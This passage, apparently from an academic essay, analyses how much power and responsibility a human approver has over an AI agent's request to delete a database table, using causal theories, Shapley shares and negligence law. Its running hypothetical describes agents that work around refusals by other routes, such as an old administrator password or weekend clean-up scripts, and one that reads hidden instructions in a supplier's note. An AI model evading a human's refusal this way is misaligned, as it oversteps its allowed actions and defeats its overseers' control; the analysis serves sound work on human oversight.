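Bulling and Jamroga think the worst case is appropriate for security protocols and for systems where lives are at stake. Whether it suits an approver depends largely on how far they can trust the measured policy. An engineer who estimates d in ordinary conditions learns little about an agent that has just read hidden instructions in a supplier's note. But if the agent's tools permit a workaround that never fails, the worst-case power is zero however rarely the agent uses it, which poorly describes an approver whose refusals work 70% of the time. The measured figure is therefore more useful for answering today's request, and the worst-case figure for deciding which tools the agent should have at all.

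### Twenty refusals

A power that looks ample for one request can be small over many. Suppose an agent asks to delete 20 different tables, the person refuses every time, and each refusal leaves only a 0.05 chance that the table goes anyway. If the chances are independent, all 20 tables survive with probability 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, and the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

By the fourteenth refusal, a loss is more likely than not. The approver had a 0.70 probability of securing the one old table. To have the same probability of securing all 20 tables, the approver would need each refusal to leave no more than about a 0.018 chance of loss.

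Bulling and Jamroga give what amounts to the limiting case. At every step, one player has the same chance, short of certainty, of holding off an event. The player could in principle hold it off for ever, but the probability of doing so is zero. Similarly, an agent that can keep asking without limit, with a fixed and independent chance of finding a workaround after each refusal, will eventually delete something, so the approver can delay the first loss but can't prevent it.

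Runs of the same agent are often not independent, because they share the same model, tools and passwords. Suppose that in 5% of installations the agent holds an old administrator password and always uses it after a refusal, while in the others it has no workaround. Each refusal still leaves a 0.05 chance of losing the table. But the chance of losing at least one of the 20 tables is now only 0.05, because either every refusal in an installation fails or none does. The average loss is one table in both cases, but with the shared password it is concentrated in the few installations that lose all 20 tables, rather than spread across many.

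Weaker dependence between the refusals lowers the chance of at least one loss by less. If half the installations have a 0.09 chance of a loss per refusal and half have 0.01, the chance of at least one loss is 0.52. Dependence can also raise the chance. If the agent's password opens exactly one of the 20 tables and nobody knows which, each table has a 0.05 chance of being deleted, but the agent is certain to delete one of them. So when the chance per refusal is 0.05, the chance of at least one loss can be anywhere from 0.05 to 1. Someone who knows only d can't work out how much power the approver has over the whole series.

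Correlation also changes what the approver can do after the first failure. One workaround gives no warning of another if the chances are independent, but when the agent has the shared password, the approver can infer from the first lost table that the other refusals will fail too. A person who then stops the agent may save the remaining 19 tables. Baum and Laux also describe people who exercise control in advance, by setting limits on what a system may do before it runs. An approver who can withdraw the agent's access to the database may be able to secure all the tables with a probability close to 1. On this view of control, much of an approver's power may come from options other than approving or refusing a request.

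### Responsibility without the power to prevent

If the agent was certain to find a workaround, the approver had no power to save the table, so one might conclude that they aren't responsible for its loss. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen held that people are responsible for a consequence only if they could have prevented it.

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, rejects this view by distinguishing two kinds of control. Suppose a driver turns the wheel and guides a car to the right. Unknown to the driver, the steering is broken, and the car would have gone right even if the driver had tried to turn left. The driver has guidance control, because they steered the car, but lacks regulative control, the power to make it go elsewhere. Fischer argues that responsibility requires only guidance control.

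*The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992) applies the distinction to consequences in two cases. In the first, Sam decides to shoot a mayor. His friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would force him to shoot if he wavered, but Sam never wavers and the device does nothing. Sam is responsible for the mayor's death even though he couldn't have prevented it. In the second, a missile is heading for Washington, and Joan can divert it to a different part of the city but not away from it. Joan is responsible for which part the missile hits, but not for its hitting Washington.

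Their test has two stages. First, the person's way of deciding must respond to reasons, meaning that in some possible situation they would have had a reason to act differently and would have done so. Second, it must be true that a different action would have led to a different result, assuming the same type of process had operated and no idle backup had started up. Sam passes because Jack's device was an idle backup, but Joan fails because the missile was already on its way.

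An approver whose agent would certainly have used a workaround is in Sam's position. If they read the request and would have refused it given a good reason, and if refusing would have saved the table had there been no workarounds, they guided the deletion and can be responsible for it. The approver in the workflow that published a post after either answer is closer to Joan, because the process that led to the post never depended on their choice. The route view leads to the same verdicts, largely because both tests set aside backups that never began. In the case of the old table, the approver had guidance control and could also have given the table a 0.70 probability of surviving.

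Fischer and Ravizza add a condition that could excuse too many approvers. A person isn't responsible for a consequence if they brought it about solely because they believed they couldn't prevent it. A reviewer who approves only because they believe the agent "will find another way anyway" would seem to escape responsibility for the deletion. This is tolerable if d really is 0.99, but if d is 0.30, the belief is false, and a careless false belief shouldn't excuse anyone. The condition also has requirements about what the person knew, which might exclude this reviewer, but the paper doesn't develop them.

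Another of Fischer's examples makes it less certain how his view applies to agents. John sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have killed him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John is responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child, and explains this by holding the actual conditions in the world fixed. The sharks were already in the water, whereas Jack's device never switched on. Fischer admits that the idea of a triggering event is unclear in some cases, and an agent's policy of working around refusals seems to be one of them. Like the sharks, the policy is already there before the person answers, but it leads to a workaround only if the person refuses. The device seems the better comparison if the agent would have had to start something new, such as writing another script. The sharks are the closer match if the agent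 had already scheduled the second deletion and would have left it in place after a refusal.

### Where to set p

If the probability p is 0.70, the approver "had control" if control requires p to be at least 0.50, but not if it requires 0.95. Any such threshold looks arbitrary. Baum and Laux acknowledge a similar difficulty for rules about human oversight, because no independent standard establishes what is "safe enough".

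We can describe an approver's position without a threshold by reporting the highest p for which the formula holds, and "0.70" is more informative than "in control" or "not in control". A regulator or a company that has to pass or fail a system does need a threshold. *Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2023) presents a logic for reasoning about groups that let the probability of harm become unacceptably high, but someone still has to decide what probability is unacceptable.

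In their 2026 paper, Gladyshev and colleagues propose two ways to assign responsibility without a fixed threshold. They begin with a patient who has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and a medical adviser who can choose treatments that reduce this to 55%, 30% or 10%. The usual test of responsibility asks whether the adviser could have prevented the death. Under that test, even an adviser who picked the worst treatment would not be responsible, because no treatment is certain to prevent the death. The researchers suggest holding people responsible for not choosing the safest option or, more leniently, for increasing the risk. The approver of the old table is responsible in both ways if refusal is the baseline.

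Neither standard removes the need for judgement. In a second example, a self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its present speed, 0.005% if it speeds up and none if it pulls over. Under the stricter standard, the car should always pull over, and a reviewer would refuse almost any request that carried a risk. The lenient standard lets the car keep its speed, but it also counts an approval that raises the risk from 0.0010% to 0.0011%, so a reviewer would want to know how large an increase has to be before it matters.

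The choice of p is somewhat arbitrary, like that of a speed limit, but there are reasons to prefer some values over others, including how much the table is worth, whether anyone can restore it, and how many requests there are. A rule that every refusal must hold with probability 0.95 still allows a 0.64 chance of at least one loss in 20 independent refusals. It would make more sense to limit the total chance of a loss over a month's work, or over everything the agent does on one database, than to set a limit for each request.

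### What to tell the owner

The owner of the missing table may find this measure of power irrelevant. The approver's power was 0.70 in every run that reached this request, so it can't explain why the table is missing in this one. In the nightly job example, the approver's power to save the table was 0.50, even though refusing would not have saved it in that run.

Some logicians define a power to prevent for single cases. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) distinguishes active responsibility, for making something happen, from passive responsibility, for letting it happen. The test for passive responsibility holds the environment's actual behavior fixed and checks whether the person could have prevented the result by choosing differently. This test works for the nightly job. For the old table, it would require assuming a coupling, which brings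 back all the difficulties of the previous view.

A defender can reply that the power to prevent describes the approver's position and bears on how we should judge their answer, and that it was never meant to explain a single deletion. Gladyshev and colleagues point out that the law punishes some people for creating a risk whether or not anyone is hurt, as with reckless driving or leaving a gun where a child can reach it. Similarly, it seems right to say that an approver who knowingly raised the chance of losing a table from 0.30 to 0.90 without a good reason acted badly, even if the table survived. But that doesn't settle who should pay for a missing table. The owner also needs to know which route the deletion took, and the approver's power to prevent it would have been 0.70 on any route.

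## Which outcome and which alternative are compared

The figure of 0.70 is the chance that the table survives the agent's whole job, whatever route the agent takes, if the person presses a plain Reject button. It depends on how we describe the loss and which other answer we compare with the approval. Changing either choice will give a different number for the same agent, and much of the disagreement between the four views comes from these choices.

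### How narrowly to describe the outcome

Suppose the job lasts a week. The approved command runs at once, but the workarounds are slow, because most of them are clean-up scripts that the agent schedules for the weekend. After a denial, the table still has a 0.30 chance of going by the end of the week, but only a 0.02 chance of going today. Suppose also that the company clears out old tables every December, and that this removes any table like this one with probability 0.90. By the end of the year, then,

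a = 1 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.99

d = 1 − 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.93.

| Outcome | a | d | Chance of avoiding it by refusing | Share of cases after approval that a refusal would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone by the end of the year | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 6–7% |
| Gone by the end of the week | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 67–78% |
| Gone today | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 98–100% |
| Gone through the approved command | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

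An approver who wants to play down the approval can correctly say that the table would probably have been removed by December anyway. The owner can also correctly say that the approval removed a table they needed this afternoon. The week's figures may not meet Lewis's 1986 requirement of a large factor, but today's factor of 45 easily does. On the route view, the verdict is the same in every row, because that view ignores workarounds and clear-outs that never touched the table.

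Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, discusses how finely we should describe events. The outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually even if he hadn't been hanged, so one might argue that the hanging didn't cause his death. The natural reply is that he would have died a different death. But Lewis thinks there is no determinate answer to how much later, or in how different a manner, a death must occur to count as a different one. He thinks we may assume different answers on different occasions, but may not switch partway through an argument. So someone who says that a denial would only have postponed the deletion can't then say that the approval caused the deletion because a weekend deletion would have been a different event.

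If an outcome is described very narrowly, too many things count as its causes. If a full stomach slows a poison, the victim's dinner helps determine the exact time of death, yet nobody would say the dinner killed them. Similarly, if the outcome is "gone at seven seconds past 2:03", a busy server that delayed the command by four seconds counts as one of its causes.

Lewis's solution is to imagine a range of changes to the possible cause and see whether the effect would change in time or manner, or fail to happen. If the person had typed "yes, but wait until tonight" or "yes, but keep a copy", the deletion would probably have changed to match. The approval therefore influenced the deletion. The agent's unused clean-up script did not, because the deletion would have been the same if the script had been different. This test doesn't require us to decide whether a deletion tonight would have been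 the same event.

The paper deals only with deterministic laws, so it is hard to apply to agents whose outputs are sampled. An agent reads everything in its transcript, so a greeting typed an hour earlier can also change when and how it deletes the table. Lewis would neglect small differences, but this one may be large in a single run. It seems better to compare the chances of each result. Over many runs, the wording of the approval would change those chances, while the greeting would hardly affect them.

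The outcome in the last row, "gone through the approved command", is narrow in a less useful way. If the block works, every approver has complete control over that outcome, even when the agent is certain to remove the table by other means.

The narrower description, "gone today", is easier to defend because an earlier deletion can cause a worse loss. If a backup runs at midnight, a deletion this afternoon destroys the day's entries for good, while one at the weekend leaves a copy to restore.

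### Approval as opposed to what

Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, uses a drug trial example from Humphreys in which patients recover with probability 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose and 0.9 on a strong dose. To find out whether a moderate dose causes recovery, we might compare it with not taking a moderate dose, which could mean taking either the placebo or the strong dose. If those are equally likely, the chance of recovery without the moderate dose is 0.55, and the moderate dose appears to hinder recovery. If placebos outnumber strong doses by more than five to two, it appears to help. But a drug's effect on a patient can't depend on how many placebos the doctors hand out.

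"Not approving" is ambiguous in the same way. Here are some things that might have happened instead of the approval, with made-up chances that the table goes by the end of the week:

| Instead of the approval | Chance the table goes | Effect of approving (0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, so the agent stays paused | 0 | Raises it |
| "No, finance still uses that table" | 0.05 | Raises it |
| A plain Reject | 0.30 | Raises it |
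| "No, that's too slow, find a quicker way" | 0.95 | Lowers it |

Measuring d by averaging over a team's typed denials gives 0.50 if half of them mention finance and half complain about speed, but 0.86 if nine in ten complain about speed, even though the agent responds to each message the same way in both cases. Fenton-Glynn notes a similar complication in an example about a bomb, where a person might have made more than one other decision.

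The usual remedy is to name the alternative. Philosophers call this contrastive causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes versions that add a contrast to the cause, to the effect or to both. Jonathan Schaffer adds one to both. Weber and De Bal report that he takes causation to relate four things, so a full causal claim has the form "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are sets of alternatives.

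Fenton-Glynn adds contrasts to the definition behind the route view, so that the comparison has to use the alternative we name. In the example, a patient recovers with probability 0.1 after no dose of a medicine, 0.9 after one dose and 0.5 after two, because two are an overdose. The doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers. Giving two doses rather than none caused the recovery, but giving two rather than one did not, and we would say that the patient recovered despite the second dose. The unrevised definition counts the two doses as a cause because it requires only that some alternative would have made recovery less likely.

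Whether the approval caused the deletion also depends on the alternative. It did compared with pressing Reject, but not compared with demanding a quicker way, which would have put the table in slightly more danger. Saying only that the approval caused the deletion leaves the alternative unstated, although most people would assume it is Reject.

A contrast can also cover several alternatives. Fenton-Glynn imagines a driver who crashes at 50 miles per hour on a road where the risk rises steadily with speed. Driving at 50 rather than any lower speed caused the crash, but driving at 50 rather than any higher speed did not. Northcott (2008) argues that a contrastive claim is well defined only if all the alternatives stand in the right relation to the effect or none does. "Approving rather than pressing Reject or mentioning finance" passes this test. "Approving rather than sending a denial" fails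 it if the denials include the demand for speed, so we should split that claim up rather than average over the denials.

### Refusal, silence and never being asked

Humphreys proposed always comparing a cause with a neutral state, such as the placebo. Hitchcock objects that some causes have no suitable neutral state. If zero blood pressure is the neutral state, dangerously high pressure counts as good for survival, because everyone with zero blood pressure dies. If healthy blood pressure is the neutral state, it makes no difference to survival, because nothing can raise or lower a chance relative to itself. Making refusal the neutral answer has the same drawback, because a refusal that saved a table would not count as having saved it.

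Silence has some claim to be the natural comparison. Lewis points out that the smallest change that would remove an event is to replace it with one almost exactly like it. For an approval at 2:03, that might be an approval at 2:04, after which the agent would probably still delete the table. But Lewis says that when we imagine that a cause hadn't happened, we usually imagine it cut cleanly out of history, with nothing similar left behind. Cutting out the approval this way leaves an unanswered request, not a refusal. An agent that would certainly work around a denial, but would wait if it got no answer, would delete the table after either an approval or a refusal, so the approval makes a difference only when compared with silence.

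That comparison is fair only if the approver could really have stayed silent. Some software might treat an unanswered request as a denial after ten minutes, in which case silence carries the same 0.30 risk as Reject. With two reviewers, one reviewer's silence can even have the same effect as approving. Lewis describes soldiers who hear a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" and who always obey the senior officer. Suppose an agent's software follows the senior reviewer's answer if there is one and otherwise the junior's, and both approve. The senior reviewer's approval made the deletion possible compared with a refusal, but it made no difference compared with silence, because the junior's approval would have released the command anyway.

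The alternative "if nobody had asked" removes the request as well as the answer. It could mean that the agent never thought of deleting the table, which would then almost certainly have survived. It could also mean that the agent had no approval step and went straight ahead. Suppose an agent preparing a request for a reviewer checks what else uses the table, and without this check the chance of deletion would be 0.97. Compared with having no approval step, asking the approver and getting a yes made the deletion less likely. This comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to install the step, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the approver's answer, because part of the difference comes from the agent's check.

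### Sooner rather than later

Comparing the effect with a specific alternative outcome can show what the approver of a persistent agent changed. In another of Fenton-Glynn's medical examples, a patient can recover quickly, slowly or not at all. The treatment makes a quick recovery more likely and a slow one less likely, but leaves the chance of no recovery at 0.1. If the doctor withholds the treatment and the patient recovers slowly, withholding it caused a slow recovery rather than a quick one, but didn't cause a slow recovery rather than none.

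Now suppose an agent is so persistent that a denial only delays it:

| Answer | Gone today | Gone later this week | Still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Deny | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

To pass Fenton-Glynn's test, the approval must make the actual result more likely than a denial would, and the denial must make the contrasting result more likely than the approval would. The approval caused the table to be removed today rather than later, because the chance of removal today was 0.90 with approval and 0.02 with denial, and the chance of later removal was 0 with approval and 0.88 with denial. It didn't cause the table to be removed today rather than survive, because the chance of survival was 0.10 either way. The approver's answer therefore mattered if the owner needed the table on Tuesday but not if they needed it next month, even though the approved command removed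 the table.

### A better plan or a workaround

An agent that keeps working after a denial may free the disk space the user wanted without touching the table. Suppose that after 1,000 denials, 550 agents free the space by emptying caches and compressing old logs, 150 give up and report that they couldn't finish, and 300 remove the table by another route. Only the 300 count towards d, which is therefore 0.30. Counting every agent that freed the space would give 0.85 and wrongly suggest that refusals hardly work, even though most of those agents left the table alone, as a good assistant should.

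The distinction depends on the result, not the agent's method. If the table is still in place, the agent hasn't worked around the denial, even if it switched to an entirely different tool. An agent that removes the table while tidying something else has brought about the refused outcome, even if its plan looked harmless.

How we count some cases depends on why the reviewer refused. Suppose that in 100 of the 550 acceptable cases the agent frees part of the space by moving the table to an archive under a new name. If the reviewer was afraid of losing the data, this is a sensible compromise and d stays at 0.30. If the reviewer refused because finance's software looks for the table by its old name, archiving breaks that software just as deletion would. The outcome to count is then "finance can't find the table", and d is 0.40. The same outcome must be used for a, since an approved agent might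 also archive the table instead of deleting it.

### Who chooses

On the chance-raising view, whoever makes the causal claim chooses the comparison. Hitchcock thinks that context usually supplies the alternative, but that the facts then settle whether the claim is true. On Hitchcock's account, the full causal information is the chance of the outcome under every possible value of the cause. A doctor who knows the chance of recovery at each dose doesn't also need to know whether a given dose "really" causes recovery. An approver who knew the chance of deletion after each possible reply would be in the same position.

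On the route view, the person who builds the model chooses which outcome and alternative to compare, because the model's variables determine which ones it includes. The model must still meet the conditions on acceptable models. The view that each run has its own fact requires the most exact choice, down to the wording of the refusal.

If control is the power to prevent, someone has to specify the outcome but not the alternative, because the approver's power depends on the best answer open to them. That answer gives the table a 0.70 probability of surviving if the approver has only two buttons, and 0.95 if they have a text box and know that finance uses the table.

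The approver's understanding shouldn't determine which outcome and alternative are compared, even though people consent to what they think they are being asked. When a reviewer approved what looked like an ordinary email to an auditor, the approval released the invoice rows whether or not the reviewer knew they were in the file. Using the approver's understanding would also reward carelessness, because a person who never read the request would have caused nothing in particular. What the approver understood does matter to whether we should blame them and to which answers they could have used, since a reviewer who has never heard of finance's software can't mention it in a denial.

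It seems better to describe the outcome by what the owner stands to lose, and to compare the approval with another answer the approver could have given. A company can settle both in advance by recording, with each request, the loss the approver should prevent and the replies the screen allows. If the recorded aim is to keep a table available until the audit in June, an approver can't defend its deletion in March by arguing that the December clear-out would have deleted it anyway.

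## How large a share an approval has

Suppose the company records that the approver should keep the old table available until the end of the week, and the screen offers only Approve and Reject. This fixes the two chances at a = 0.90 and d = 0.30. Measures of the approval's share in the deletion still range from a third to 86%, because they combine these chances in different ways.

The table below applies the main measures to the approver and the agent. The agent's figures compare it with an agent that would have left the database table alone, in which case nothing would have deleted that table.

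| Measure | Formula for the approver | Approver | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in chance | a − d | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Excess fraction | (a − d) / a | 0.667 | 1 |
| Causal power | (a − d) / (1 − d) | 0.857 | 0.90 |
| Probability of necessity | from (a − d) / a to min(a, 1 − d) / a | 0.667 to 0.778 | 1 |
| Shapley division | (a − d) / 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Actual causation | none | Yes | Yes |

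### What each number counts

The difference in chance is the average number of extra deletions that each approval causes. A company needs this figure to decide whether its reviewers should refuse such requests, because refusing a thousand of them would save 600 tables, with 300 deleted instead of 900.

The excess fraction divides the same 600 by the 900 deletions that follow approvals. It is useful to someone who looks back over a year's missing tables and wants to know what proportion a policy of refusing would have saved. The probability of necessity is the chance that one particular missing table would have been kept if the request had been refused. It is higher than the excess fraction if approvals sometimes save tables that a refusal would have lost.

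The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed causal power in 1997. It divides the 600 by the 700 tables that would have survived a denial, to estimate how often a cause produces its effect when nothing else is going to. Cheng assumes that the other causes operate in the same way whether or not this one is present. That is true of the nightly job, which runs whatever the person answers, and there the formula gives

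(0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90,

which is exactly the approved command's own chance of working. But an agent's workarounds start only after a denial. The command that deletes the old table also works 90% of the time, yet the formula gives 0.857. If the agent were so persistent that d was 0.90 as well, the formula would give zero for a command that still worked nine times in ten.

The route view's definition of actual causation can establish that an approval was a cause, but it doesn't measure the approval's share. In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) assign a strength to each causal link between one state of a system and the next, including in systems that involve chance. They consider every state the system could have been in, rather than looking for one suitable set of facts to hold fixed. However, they analyse only two consecutive moments. They acknowledge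 that over longer periods the method ignores the states in between, so it can't yet deal with a process that starts and then fails. An approved command that stops at a locked file is one such process.

Most of these figures can add up to more than one across contributors. The approver and the agent have excess fractions of 0.667 and 1, and their differences in chance add up to 1.50. The totals can exceed one without error because many of the deletions needed both of them, and either could have prevented those, so nobody can use these figures to split a bill between them.

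### Dividing the deletion between approver and agent

The usual way to get shares that add up to the whole comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games, in which players produce a total together and then divide it. We imagine the players joining one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each with the amount the total rises when they join. A player's share is the average of their credits across all the orders. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses this method to divide a group's blame among its members.

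For the old table, the total is the chance of deletion, and we need its value for every group of players:

v(nobody) = 0

v(approver alone) = 0

v(agent alone) = d = 0.30

v(both) = a = 0.90.

The approver adds nothing by joining first and 0.60 by joining second, an average of 0.30. The agent adds 0.30 by joining first and 0.90 by joining second, an average of 0.60. These two shares add up to 0.90, and the approver's share is a third of that total.

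These values depend on several assumptions. There are only two players, and nothing else threatens the table. An absent approver is treated as one who presses Reject, and an absent agent as one that leaves the table alone. Both orders count equally, although in the real run the agent asked before the person answered.

The approver's share depends on the assumptions. If we treat an absent approver as one who stays silent, the agent remains paused, v(agent alone) is zero, and each player gets 0.45. If we instead add the engineer who connected the agent to the database, without whom nothing could have been deleted, the approver's share falls to 0.20, and the agent and the engineer get 0.35 each. Anyone who reports a Shapley share therefore has to list the players too.

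In the two-player game, the approver's share can never exceed half the total, even if a refusal is certain to save the table. If a workaround is certain, the approver's share is zero, even though the approved command deleted the table. For the clumsy clean-up script, where a is 0.50 and d is 0.81, the approver's share is −0.155 and the agent's is 0.655. The negative share credits the approver with lowering the risk, which is fair to their decision but doesn't help explain why the script removed the table.

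*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) restates a theorem that explains the method's appeal: it is the only method that divides up exactly the total, gives equal contributors equal shares, and bases each player's share solely on what they add to each group, never lowering the share when they add more.

They also compared it with other methods in simulations, dividing blame for the gap between a team's expected score and the best it could have achieved. In one simulation, a program steered across a grid of hazards, and a second program could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so, much as an approver can block an agent. The second program planned around an estimate of how often the first would choose well. Its decisions were best for the team when this estimate was correct, so a method that encourages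 good oversight should have blamed it least in that case. Marginal contribution, which is how much the score would rise if one player alone switched to their best policy, did this, but the Shapley value did not. A supervisor who cared only about minimizing their Shapley blame could therefore do better by acting on an incorrect estimate of how often the system chooses well.

Marginal contribution is the counterpart of a − d, and it did badly in the other simulation. Four programs had all made the wrong choice, and the researchers varied how many would have had to choose differently to prevent the loss. When one would have been enough, marginal contribution assigned each program the whole loss, for a total of four times the loss. When two were needed, it assigned no blame, because no program could have prevented the loss alone. The Banzhaf index, which resembles the Shapley value but gives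 every group of players equal weight, assigned too much blame when two were needed. The blame assigned by the Shapley value always added up to exactly the loss.

The same thing can happen with human safeguards. If any one of four reviewers could have stopped a deletion by objecting, the difference in chance for each reviewer is one. If stopping it took two objections and nobody objected, the difference for each is zero, because a single objection would not have been enough.

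Triantafyllou and colleagues designed a compromise called average participation, which never assigns more total blame than the loss and passes a weaker version of the oversight test. It assigns less blame as a task needs more coordination. They also proved that no method can assign the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, give nothing to players who make no difference, and never increase a player's blame for choosing a better policy. They conclude that there is no single best method. When they had to estimate the programs' policies and put the estimates straight into the Shapley formula, it usually assigned a program too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. An approver whose d comes from a few dozen restarts therefore has reason to ask for the margin of error.

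### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from actual causation and grade it. A cause has a degree of responsibility of

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of zero. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote already matters and has a degree of 1.

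The degree of responsibility is based on the 2001 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets us suppose things that never happened, and k counts only the facts that such a supposition changes. In the old table, even if a refusal would have led to a workaround, we only have to hold fixed that no workaround occurred. Since none actually did, this changes no facts, so k is zero and the approver's degree is 1, whatever the value of d. For that table, the degree is therefore no more informative than the plain yes.

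*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) adapts the measure to sequences of decisions and counts every fact we hold fixed, including those we keep at their actual values. In one example, an assassin poisons a victim's water and would have poisoned it later if it had still been clean. On this count, the backup plan lowers the assassin's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2. They think people shouldn't be able to reduce their responsibility this way, so their own family of measures leaves out a person's own backups. Leaving these out doesn't change an approver's degree, because the workaround belongs to the agent.

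On their count, then, the approver's degree is 1 if a refusal would have saved the table and 1/2 if the agent would have used one workaround. With a probability of necessity of 0.70, the expected degree is

0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 1/2 = 0.85.

If the agent would have tried three workarounds in turn, each sure to succeed, the approver's degree falls to 1/4. The degree in this version therefore depends on how persistent the agent is, but only through the number of workarounds, not how likely the agent was to use them, unless someone averages over possible runs as in the calculation above.

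In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) do this averaging with Gumbel-max noise. They draw several sets of random numbers that fit what happened, work out each player's degree for each set and take the mean. In simulated card games, with ten sets per game, the estimates came within 0.25 of the true degrees in more than three quarters of attempts. For many games, the exact degrees could not have been calculated even with unlimited computing, because the record of play, like an agent's log, didn't contain enough information about the random draws.

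Disputes about what counts as a cause also affect degrees of responsibility. In the 2022 simulations, Triantafyllou and colleagues corrected what they considered errors in two standard definitions of causation, one of them Halpern's modified version. The total change in the players' degrees of responsibility reached 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

These degrees need not add up to one, and they are bad at comparing people within a case. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) has an example that is easy to adapt. Suppose saving the table would have required an administrator and at least one of two reviewers. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although only the administrator was indispensable. A Shapley division gives the administrator 2/3 and each reviewer 1/6. However, we can compare degrees of responsibility between cases, whereas a Shapley share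 makes sense only alongside the other shares in the same case.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person believed before acting or, in a legal setting, what they should have believed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The same values apply if ten reviewers each approve one of ten clean-up commands that look alike, one command deletes a table, and nobody could have known which.

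### Blameworthiness and the cost of refusing

An approver may have had a good reason not to refuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, therefore reduce the difference in chance when the alternative would have been costly. Compared with another answer x, the blameworthiness of approving is

[P(E = 1 | do(approve)) − P(E = 1 | do(x))] × (N − c) / N,

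or zero if x would have made the outcome more likely. Here c is the extra cost of x, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The approver's overall degree is the highest value for any alternative.

Suppose N is 10, a refusal costs 1 because it delays the job, and silence costs 5 because it stops all the agent's work. Approving scores 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54 compared with refusing, and 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 compared with silence. The approver's degree of blame is the higher score, 0.54. If N is 100, costs matter less and the scores become 0.594 and 0.855, so the approver is now blamed mainly for answering instead of staying silent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective.

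The analyst can choose whose probabilities to use. A driver who has drunk several beers may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may not have read the warnings that came with a drug, but that should not excuse either of them. Likewise, if an approver wrongly thought a refusal would be useless, we should still judge them by the measured value of d.

Blameworthiness is harder to measure in groups. If many fishermen overfish and each rightly expects the others to do the same, no individual could have saved the stock. Each may then have a degree of blameworthiness well below an equal share, even though the group, treated as one agent, has a degree close to 1. A panel of reviewers who each expect to be outvoted is in the same position. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the group's blameworthiness first and then divide it among the members with the Shapley value.

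*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) applies the measure to decisions that people and AI systems share. In its main case, a weak image classifier checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. It decides alone when it is confident and otherwise refers the case to a doctor, simulated by a stronger classifier. The paper compares this arrangement with one in which the simulated doctor reads every image.

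The shared system made 73 errors that the doctor alone would have avoided and 85 that the doctor would have made too. The classifier had referred only two of the 85 to the doctor. Qi and colleagues assign those two errors to the doctor and the other 156 to the classifier and whoever designed the rule for referring cases. The 156 include 83 errors that a referral would not have prevented, because Qi and colleagues hold that a responsible system should have referred those cases anyway.

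The count is possible because a program stands in for the doctor and can read every image, so its decision in each case is known. The equivalent for an approved agent would be to replay every run with a refusal in place of the approval, which raises the problem of coupling. The overall score is less convincing. Qi and colleagues treat a fall from 0.896 to 0.831 in the F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, as the degree of blameworthiness, but they define that degree as a difference in the probability of an error.

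### How courts have divided losses by probability

Courts often have to decide who pays for a harm that might have happened anyway. In English and American negligence law, claimants usually have to show that, more likely than not, they would have escaped the harm if the defendant had taken proper care. If they show this, they recover the whole loss, and otherwise they recover nothing.

Under this rule, a negligent approver would pay for the whole old table, since the probability of necessity is at least 0.667. Over a thousand approvals, they would pay for all 900 missing tables, including 200 to 300 that a refusal wouldn't have saved. If d were 0.50, the probability of necessity would lie between 0.444 and 0.556, so the coupling would determine whether the owner got everything or nothing.

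In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor negligently dismissed a lump under a patient's arm as harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by nine months. The delay cut his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. Because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment, the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, rejected his claim by three votes to two. It also refused to treat the lost chance as an injury in itself. Baroness Hale, in the majority, pointed out that the all-or-nothing rule suits both sides, because a claimant with a 60% case doesn't want damages cut by 40%, and a defendant with a 70% chance of not having caused the harm doesn't want to pay 30% of the damages.

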